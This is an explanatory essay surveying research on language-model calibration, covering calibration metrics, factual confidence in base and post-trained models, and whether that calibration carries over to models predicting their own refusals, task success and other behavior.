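# Does calibration on factual questions transfer to models predicting their own behavior?

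## What would it mean for calibration to carry over from facts to oneself?

After a language model names the capital of Australia, a user can ask how sure it is that its answer is right. A user can also ask the model how likely it is to refuse a request about explosives. The model can answer both questions with a percentage. Over many such questions, a researcher can check how accurate these percentages are by looking up the facts in the first case, and by sending the requests and counting the refusals in the second.

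A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted outcomes occur. This is easy to test on factual questions because answer keys exist. It is harder to test on a model's predictions of its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioral tests cover only a small part of the situations a deployed model may meet, and that long interactions with tools take substantial resources to set up. If good calibration on facts carried over to behavior, a developer could test a model on factual questions and then rely on its predictions of how it will act. Whether it does carry over is an empirical question, but the terms need to be defined first, since researchers use even "calibration" in two senses.

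### Calibration, discrimination and their scores

The usual definition, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, adopt, is that among the predictions a model makes with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Of the things to which it gives 80%, about 80% happen. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write perfect calibration as

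$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,1],$$

where *S* is the stated confidence and *C* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This is a property of a collection of predictions, so a lone "80%" is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. It is also separate from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated.

Real data seldom contain many predictions at exactly 80%, so researchers sort predictions into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and outcome across the bins, with each bin weighted by its size:

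$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here *N* is the number of predictions, acc is the share of predictions in bin *B<sub>m</sub>* that were correct, and conf is the average confidence in that bin. A perfect ECE is zero. The result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each.

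The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

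Discrimination is something else: how well the predictions separate cases that turn out one way from cases that turn out the other, whatever their average level. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw at random one case where the event happened and one where it did not. AUROC is the chance that the case where it happened got the higher prediction, with ties counting as half:

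$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-).$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The score depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding ten points to each doesn't change it.

An example shows how far these scores can differ. A model estimates its chance of completing each of 100 tasks, then completes 30 of them. The base rate, which is the frequency of the event across all cases, is therefore 30%. The table compares four ways the model might have made its predictions, with the predictions grouped into ten bins of equal width.

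| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 30% on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 60% on 40 tasks (24 completed), 10% on the other 60 (6 completed) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 95% on the 30 tasks it completes, 85% on the 70 it fails | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

If the model predicts 80% for every task, all its predictions fall in one bin and the ECE is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If it predicts 30% for every task, the ECE is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated. The model can therefore reach an ECE of zero using only its overall success rate, but its predictions are useless for deciding which tasks to give it because they are all the same. The Brier score captures both problems. It falls by 0.25 when the prediction changes from 80% to 30%, and by another 0.06 when the predictions begin to distinguish easier tasks from harder ones.

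The model that gives 95% and 85% scores worst on ECE but has perfect discrimination. An overseer with a record of past outcomes could correct it by reading 95% as success and 85% as failure. The model that gives 30% to everything can't be corrected this way, because its predictions don't distinguish successes from failures. AUROC therefore often matters more than ECE for testing whether a model knows anything about itself, though ECE matters more when someone has to act on the raw number without a record to correct it.

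Constant overconfidence, as in the 80% example, is plausible. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents with true success rates between 22% and 35% all overestimated their chances. A model can also rank well but be poorly calibrated. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, separated the requests it would refuse from the rest about as well as the best of the other models, but it had an ECE of 0.216 because it predicted refusal far too often.

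The two senses of "calibration" cause confusion here. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) distinguish a "frequency" sense from a "discriminatory" one and use the second throughout. When they report that models lack calibration, they mean that the models' confidence fails to rank the cases, and they leave open whether that confidence is too high. The frequency sense is older and more common, and ranking already has its own name.

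### Four things a model can predict

A model can assign probabilities to at least four kinds of target, which differ in how a researcher finds out the truth.

- A fact, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. An answer key settles it. Factual calibration is the calibration of a model's confidence that its answer to such a question is correct.
- Its own short output. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ask models, for instance, what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. Running the model on the prompt settles it, and nobody has to know anything about the world.
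- Its own success at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ask for the chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before the model attempts it. To settle this one needs a run of the model and also a test of the result.
- Its own conduct: whether it will refuse, give in to a user who pushes back, or break a rule it has been told to keep. Someone has to stage the situation, watch, and classify what the model did.

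Predictions about output, success and conduct are all self-predictions, or forecasts of a model's own later output or action. Researchers check these forecasts against what the model does in a separate run, because if the prediction stayed in the conversation, the model could act to match it.

Success belongs partly with facts and partly with conduct, and a little notation shows why. Let *q*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *x*, and let *C*(*x*, *a*) be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

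$$\Pr(\text{success on } x) = \sum_a q(a \mid x)\, C(x, a).$$

Say a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" in 70% of runs and "Sydney" in 30%, so its chance of answering correctly is 70%. The model needs only *C*, which depends on geography, to judge whether "Canberra" is right, and only *q*, which depends on its own behavior, to predict whether it will answer "Canberra". It needs both to predict whether it will answer correctly. A model could be justifiably 99% sure that Canberra is the capital and still be wrong to give itself a 99% chance of answering correctly.

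A model's confidence in a factual answer is already partly a prediction about itself. The model has no answer key, so if it reports 80% confidence, that number has to come from something like a track record of being right four times in five in similar cases. The boundary between *C* and self-prediction is therefore one of degree. The question "How sure are you that your answer is right?" still looks like a pure case of *C*, since the answer is already on the page, and Kadavath and colleagues treat it as one. They regard the validity of a proposed answer as an external fact even when the model proposed it. They contrast the probability that the answer is valid, P(True), with the probability that the model knows the answer at all, P(IK), for "I know".

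Researchers differ on how closely factual calibration is related to self-prediction. Binder and colleagues call predicting one's own factual correctness a variant of self-prediction, but note that correctness depends on a truth the model cannot access directly, whereas a property such as the second character of an output depends only on the output. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class calibration outright as a model's description of its own expected behavior. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence in a claim from judgment of one's own competence, but allow the two categories to overlap.

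Confidence on factual questions may also reflect less about the model itself than it seems to. Some questions are hard for everyone, and a model that had learned which ones could give sensible percentages without knowing anything particular about itself. Kadavath and colleagues raise this worry in a footnote. Moran and Whiting compared yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 models and found that on factual benchmarks the models largely shared one scale of difficulty, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to look before they said no. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports no consistent advantage for models predicting their own correctness over models predicting another's. Knowing which questions are generally hard may not help a model predict whether it will refuse a request that other models accept.

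### One event or a rate over many runs

Models usually generate text with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A model may therefore refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. A researcher can ask the model to predict either whether it will refuse in a single run or how often it will refuse over many runs.

Gondil tests predictions about single runs. The model reads a request, predicts whether it will refuse, and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. It then gets the same request in a fresh conversation, and its reply counts as a refusal or not. Because each outcome is a yes or no, one case shows almost nothing about how good the forecast is. Gondil therefore pools 900 cases per model (300 requests in three wordings each). ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all fit this design, as do the signal detection measures that Gondil also reports.

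Randomness in a model's behavior limits how well it can predict single events, however good its self-knowledge. If a model refuses a request in half of all runs, the best possible forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. In general, the lowest possible expected score for an event with true probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). A model whose behavior varies more between runs will therefore score worse at predicting itself, even if its forecasts match the true probabilities exactly.

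Asking for a rate avoids this. Binder and colleagues run each prompt 20 times and score the model by the mean absolute deviation between predicted and observed frequencies. In their illustration, a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated model would then predict "a" as the second character with 70% probability. Pres and colleagues propose the same kind of comparison for success. They would sample many answers to a question, then apply a proper scoring rule to the model's stated probability of answering correctly and the share of answers that were correct.

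Blandfort and Pawar measure a model's behavior as a rate under each of many conditions. For example, a condition might be a school subject, and the rate might be how often the model drops a correct answer in that subject when the user objects. They score the model's predicted rates in three ways. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the predicted and actual rates. Signed bias is the average of the predicted rate minus the actual rate, so a negative value means the model understates the behavior. Correlation across conditions measures how well the model predicts where the behavior is more common. It is the counterpart of AUROC, and a constant prediction scores zero on it.

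Scoring predictions against rates also shows when a forecaster knows only the base rate. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests in 60% of runs and never refuses the other half. A constant prediction of 30% has an ECE of zero when scored on single events, but it is off by 30 points on every request when scored against that request's rate. Measuring rates takes more runs, and some noise remains. For an event with a true rate of 50%, an estimate from twenty runs has a standard error of about 11 points, so even a perfect prediction would seem to miss. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate, for each model and test, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise, and compare the actual correlation with it.

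### Three meanings of transfer

"Calibration transfers" can mean that models with better factual calibration also predict their own behavior better. Testing this would require measuring both abilities in a set of models and checking whether they correlate. A correlation would be useful even if nobody knew its cause, because a buyer who wanted a model that predicts itself well could pick one with better factual calibration. But it is hard to establish. With a dozen models, the correlation has to reach about 0.58 to meet the conventional threshold for statistical significance. More capable models might also do better on both measures for unrelated reasons, so the comparison has to control for capability. The models' base rates of behavior also have to be comparable, because anyone, including the model itself, can easily predict the behavior of a model that refuses nearly everything.

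Carrying over can also mean that training a model to give calibrated confidence on facts improves its self-predictions. To test this, a researcher would train a model on factual confidence only, test its self-predictions before and after, and compare it with a copy trained on the same questions without the confidence targets. The researcher would also have to measure the model's behavior again after training, because training can change it. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior, that behavior shifted, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before fine-tuning.

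Discrimination would also have to improve. Training that only teaches an overconfident model to give lower numbers will reduce ECE on any task where it used to overestimate, as in the move from 80% on every question to 30% on every question. I expect this to be the easiest false positive to produce.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), models learned either to state their confidence on a single question or to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on one task did not reliably improve the other, in either direction, although training on both together brought broader gains. Both tasks concern confidence about factual answers, and predicting a refusal differs from them much more than they differ from each other. This suggests caution about expecting factual calibration to transfer to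 self-prediction.

The most ambitious claim is that both abilities draw on one internal signal, a state inside the network that tracks both how likely the model is to answer wrongly and how likely it is to refuse. Correlated answers would not be enough to show this. A researcher could train a probe (a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input) to detect wrong factual answers, then test whether it also predicts failed tasks or refusals. Changing the signal would provide stronger evidence. If the model's confidence about facts and its predictions about itself shifted together, the two would plausibly have a common source.

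Even then, the signal might have little to do with the self, since it could reflect a request's apparent difficulty or sensitivity, which any model could detect. Two controls test for this. In cross-prediction, one model predicts another's behavior, and Binder and colleagues train the predicting model on records of the target's behavior to make the comparison fair. In the generic-agent question, which Blandfort and Pawar use, the model estimates what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Even accurate self-predictions give no sign of knowledge particular to the model if they do no better than these controls.

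A shared signal and transfer through training can also occur separately. Training on trivia might teach a model only how to turn the signal into a percentage for trivia questions, leaving its predictions about refusals unchanged. Or the model might learn to give 60% where it used to give 90%, and do the same on coding tasks, without drawing on a common signal for both.

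## How well calibrated are models on factual questions?

Testing for transfer requires a model that is already calibrated on factual questions. The usual evidence that such models exist is a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested language models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Nearly all were base models, which have been trained to predict the next piece of text but not yet to act as assistants.

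### What the 2022 experiments found

The simplest test used multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probability the model gave to "B" as the next token served as its confidence in option B. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and with five solved examples in the prompt. Across tasks, calibration had no clear relation to accuracy.

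Calibration depended heavily on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model picked that option too rarely. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them, but with "none of the above" it has to judge whether each one is right. Yet when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, the 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%.

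Judging its own answers in this way is harder for a model, because its mistakes tend to be answers it rates as plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for typical answers. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated, mainly by moving the probabilities closer to the model's actual accuracy and much less by ranking correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for code and math problems than for short answers.

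The model had to be trained to give P(IK), which it does before answering. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA and fine-tuned the model to predict the share that were correct. The trained model was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. They then tested it on other kinds of question and compared it with a version trained on every dataset in the table except GSM8K. For these scores, a model counts as knowing an answer if more than half of its sampled answers were correct.

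| Test | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (completing a story) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

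In the arithmetic row, the model trained only on trivia ranked problems very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training that included arithmetic. Discrimination therefore transferred to arithmetic, but calibration mostly did not. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to everything and scored 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%. These results are another reason not to assume that calibration will transfer to predicting refusals.

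P(IK) did respond sensibly to some kinds of input it wasn't trained on. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised that estimate to 78%.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A token probability measures confidence well when the whole answer is one letter, but it works badly for open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer and split the probability between them. One alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to express its uncertainty in words. Most tests of commercial models now rely on stated confidence because the companies often don't expose token probabilities. The other alternative is to ask the same question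 many times and measure how often the answers agree.

These methods can give three different numbers for one question. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in 12 of 20 samples and Sydney in the other 8. Measured by agreement between samples, its confidence in Canberra is 60%. The exact sentence it wrote might have a probability of only 10%, since it could have worded the answer in many ways. If a user asks how sure it is, it might well reply "95%".

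The numbers differ because they measure different things. Agreement among sampled answers estimates *q*, the model's own distribution over answers, and is calibrated only if *q* matches how often the answers are right. The confidence a model states is also generated text, and it need not match *q*.

Nearly all the base models tested in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. The researchers ran more than 650 tests on trivia, hard factual questions and math, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

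Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this calibration to the training objective, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its penalty by moving some probability away from the majority answer on all such questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They also argue, with only partial proofs, that models learn these adjustments during pretraining when they are easy to learn.

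To make such an adjustment, a model has to estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word. The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers to math problems from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. However, base models became underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step before answering. Their most common answer was almost always right, but the share of samples that gave it was lower than its accuracy.

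So factual calibration in base models seems to depend on a modest kind of self-prediction, limited to which answer the model will give. The result also applies only to agreement. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied three confidence estimates to Qwen3-32B and found that the estimates disagreed. Only the one based on repeated sampling showed the model's overconfidence.

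### What post-training did

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it, first on example conversations and then usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favors replies that people rate highly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, became the standard example of post-training hurting calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's report on it for the finding that this happens even when accuracy improves. GPT-4 could still be well calibrated on some tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested it on US medical licensing questions and found that answers it gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

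One cause is that RLHF rewards a model's replies, not the accuracy of its probabilities, so the model concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in their own RLHF-trained model, but they largely fixed it on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5, which divides the log-odds between any two options by 2.5. With two options, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%, and 95% becomes 76%. Since one fixed correction mostly worked, the RLHF model must have kept much of the information about which answers were doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature would not fix.

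The kind of post-training also affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base model and a version fine-tuned only on example conversations were both fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses people's preferences between replies, was significantly miscalibrated.

The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested assistants only in this format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of training. It reports that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the user supplies it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also attribute overconfidence to scoring, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a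 wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### How recent models do

The best recent assistants can state sensible confidence percentages, at least on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One human volunteer also answered them, with internet access and a minute per question.

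The last column below, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score each forecaster would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. An actual score lower than this means the forecaster's confidence helped tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
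| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. That is a slightly unfair comparison, because it is easier to forecast the results of someone who is right a quarter of the time than of someone who is right two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 misses the 0.1875 mark, yet its confidence still carried real information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was worth no more than a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would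 have done much better to say 55% every time.

The same leading models are much less well calibrated on harder questions. In February 2026 figures for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% accuracy and a calibration error of 46 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% accuracy and an error of 50 points. Scale AI, which publishes the results, computes the error from stated confidence as a root mean square, which weights large gaps more heavily than ECE does, but this difference in formula is far too small to explain the higher errors. Some of the fault may also lie with the answer key, since one investigation suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Still, these models lower their confidence on hard questions by much less than they should. Overconfidence also appears in research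 tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself, on average, a 62% chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures and resolved 10% of them.

Newer models are not clearly better calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models answering questions as agents and found that they routinely stated 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers confidence in that range, while Claude Fable 5's confidence varied somewhat more. Results also vary by language. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) derives confidence from the probability a model assigns to a claim when it is framed as true and when it is framed as false. This improved calibration, but every method tested was poor at separating true claims from false ones in languages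 with little training data.

Developers' reports often use the word "calibration" for other measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers three sets of obscure factual questions and infers better calibration from the model's net score, which is correct answers minus incorrect ones. This score depends on both how much the model knows and how readily it declines to answer when unsure. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong has a net score of 20. If it learned more facts and got 80 right and 20 wrong, its score would rise to 60, even though it still never declined to answer.

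Pan and colleagues separate the two by measuring whether a model is more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Across 16 models, they found that this kind of refusal could be unreliable even when accuracy was high. A model's family predicted the reliability of its refusals better than its size did.

### Where stated confidence breaks down

Many commercial systems answer from documents that a search tool supplies, and the documents may be bad. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started from 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer from a passage. They then altered the questions or passages to introduce ambiguities, contradictions, missing facts and other flaws, which gave 1,600 test cases. Under mild alterations the model should still answer. Under stronger ones it should decline and give the right reason. (Declining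 here means saying that the passage doesn't support an answer, which is different from refusing a harmful request.)

All the models in *RefusalBench* were severely miscalibrated. ECE ranged from 0.406 to 0.580 when they answered and from 0.226 to 0.519 when they declined. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best overall ECE, at 0.286. More than 73% of predictions came with the highest possible confidence, though accuracy was only 40–69%. Models got no credit for declining for the wrong reason, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a defective passage often failed to lower a model's confidence, whereas the helpful article in the 2022 rodeo example raised it, as it should.

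An assistant's stated confidence can also carry no information about whether its answers are correct. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.47 and an ECE of 0.70. These figures imply that it was right only about 29% of the time, though the exact-match grading may have missed some correct answers. Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, had similar AUROCs, between 0.47 and 0.52.

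Yet this model's answers did contain some information about its errors. When Pandey and colleagues asked each question five times, agreement among the answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on math problems, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. Small size alone can't explain why stated confidence predicted errors so poorly either, because Nakkiran and colleagues' smallest base models did well when confidence was measured by agreement.

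### How far the premise holds

Base models are generally well calibrated on factual questions when their confidence is measured by the probabilities they assign to lettered options or by agreement among their short answers. Among assistants that state their confidence as a percentage, only the best are well calibrated, and only on some tests. Calibration is poor on very hard questions, on flawed documents, and for many small models.

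A test of transfer should compare an assistant's self-predictions with the same assistant's stated confidence on factual questions of similar difficulty, because self-predictions usually come from assistants and are usually stated as numbers. If a model overestimates itself on hard tasks and is just as overconfident on hard trivia, its calibration has not failed to transfer, because it was never calibrated on hard questions.

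## What does a model learn when it becomes calibrated on facts?

A model could be well calibrated on trivia because it has learned something about itself, for example that its memory of medieval bishops is incomplete. It could also be well calibrated because it has learned that questions about medieval bishops are hard for language models in general.

### A shared sense of what is hard

Moran and Whiting separated these explanations by comparing models with one another. They asked 20 models from seven developers a yes-or-no question about whether they could answer each benchmark question, and then checked whether the models could. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming. For the general-knowledge benchmark, SQuAD, they removed the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with each question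 and asked whether the model could answer without it.

If every model ranks the questions in the same order, from easiest-looking to hardest-looking, and differs only in where it switches from yes to no, then whenever two models disagree, the generally more confident one will say yes. The answers on the factual benchmarks came close to this pattern. On SQuAD, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The mathematics and programming benchmarks had no such simple structure, and the statistical method's assumptions did not hold there.

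It would be reasonable for models to share a scale of difficulty if it matched the questions they get wrong, because they also tend to fail on the same questions. On SQuAD the match was fairly good overall, with a correlation of 0.59 between how hard questions looked and how hard they were. But the correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only the questions on which models differed in both confidence and results. Much of the apparent calibration therefore came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong.

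Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs. Suppose model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't. If their confidence reflects self-knowledge, A should do better than B on such questions. They measured this with a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if confidence is unrelated to performance. The average across pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. These values are statistically distinguishable from zero but very small.

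To see how high tau could have been, the researchers kept each model's confidence paired with its own result but shuffled the questions, so that A's record on one question was compared with B's record on another. Tau was clearly higher after the shuffle. A model's confidence therefore helps separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, but it gives almost no indication of whether the model will do better than another model on the same question.

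Even the small remaining signal disappeared on SQuAD when the two models had similar overall accuracy. A strong model that answers yes more often than a weak one will partly pass the pairwise test even if its answers don't depend on the particular question.

The exception was MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where tau was 0.072 and the signal persisted between equally accurate models. It came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length before answering (median tau 0.129). When asked only whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and based their answer on how that went. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. An overseer might not mind, since a trial run is a good basis for a prediction. A model could also predict whether it will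 refuse a request by drafting a reply first, but this approach is much less practical for a long task with tools.

Other models' answers often predicted a model's success better than its own answers did. Moran and Whiting asked one or two models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a prediction. Claude 3 Haiku's own answers predicted its success on SQuAD with an AUROC of 0.62, while the average answer of all the models had an AUROC of 0.75. The average did better in six of seven comparisons and tied in the other, but for GPT-4o on SQuAD the difference was only 0.02.

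One weakness of the main tests is their coarse yes-or-no answers. Two models that are 55% and 95% sure may both say yes, and the pairwise test misses the difference. But *Generalized Correctness Models* reached a similar result by training models to give probabilities. Llama 3 70B, trained to predict whether it would answer questions from the academic benchmark MMLU correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same task, was right 78.2% of the time. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the records of eight models, also predicted the correctness of Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight. Its ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own token probabilities.

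Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Pairs of the models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a prediction based on one model will usually fit the other, even if each has private information about itself. The researchers trained probes on the internal activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, recorded while the models read a question and before they answered it. Across all questions, probes trained on a model's own activity did little or no better than probes trained on another model's. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

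On these questions, the model's own activity was the better predictor in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%. The advantage grew in the model's deeper layers, which Ashuach and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from retrieving facts from memory. In mathematics, there was no advantage at any depth. So models seem to contain a little information about their own factual knowledge that other models lack, but almost none of it shows up in the yes-or-no answers that Moran and Whiting collected.

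### What confidence training teaches

Training might teach a model to use this private information. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They defined accuracy as the probability that a model assigns to the right option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions differed in topic or difficulty from the training questions.

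The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of that gain may come from a change of format, because the untrained models stated their confidence as a number, while a probe produced the trained models' predictions.

Although the models had trained on accuracy, their confidence often tracked something else, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency. It measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

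$$\text{Consistency}(x) = 1 - \frac{H(q(\cdot \mid x))}{\log M},$$

where *q* is the model's probability distribution over the *M* options and *H* is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Consistency is 0 if the model favors no option and 1 if it always picks the same one. The table gives three made-up examples with four options each.

| Question | Probabilities the model assigns | Accuracy | Consistency |
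|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris 97%, three others 1% each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 97%, Canberra and two others 1% each | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| An obscure battle | Right answer 40%, others 30%, 20% and 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

If a model's confidence follows the consistency of its answers, it will rightly be less sure about the battle than about France. But it will be just as sure that Australia's capital is Sydney as that France's is Paris, because it gives both answers almost every time. Asking it again therefore won't reveal the mistake.

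After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B was highly confident on many questions about new medical topics, even though it almost always got those questions wrong. Its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it scored lower than that on many questions because it repeatedly chose the same wrong option.

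On arithmetic, confidence instead followed accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, since their difficulty fell between levels the models had been trained on. To check whether this was why, Yax and colleagues gave medical and academic questions to the models trained on arithmetic. The models' confidence then followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more confidence resembled consistency.

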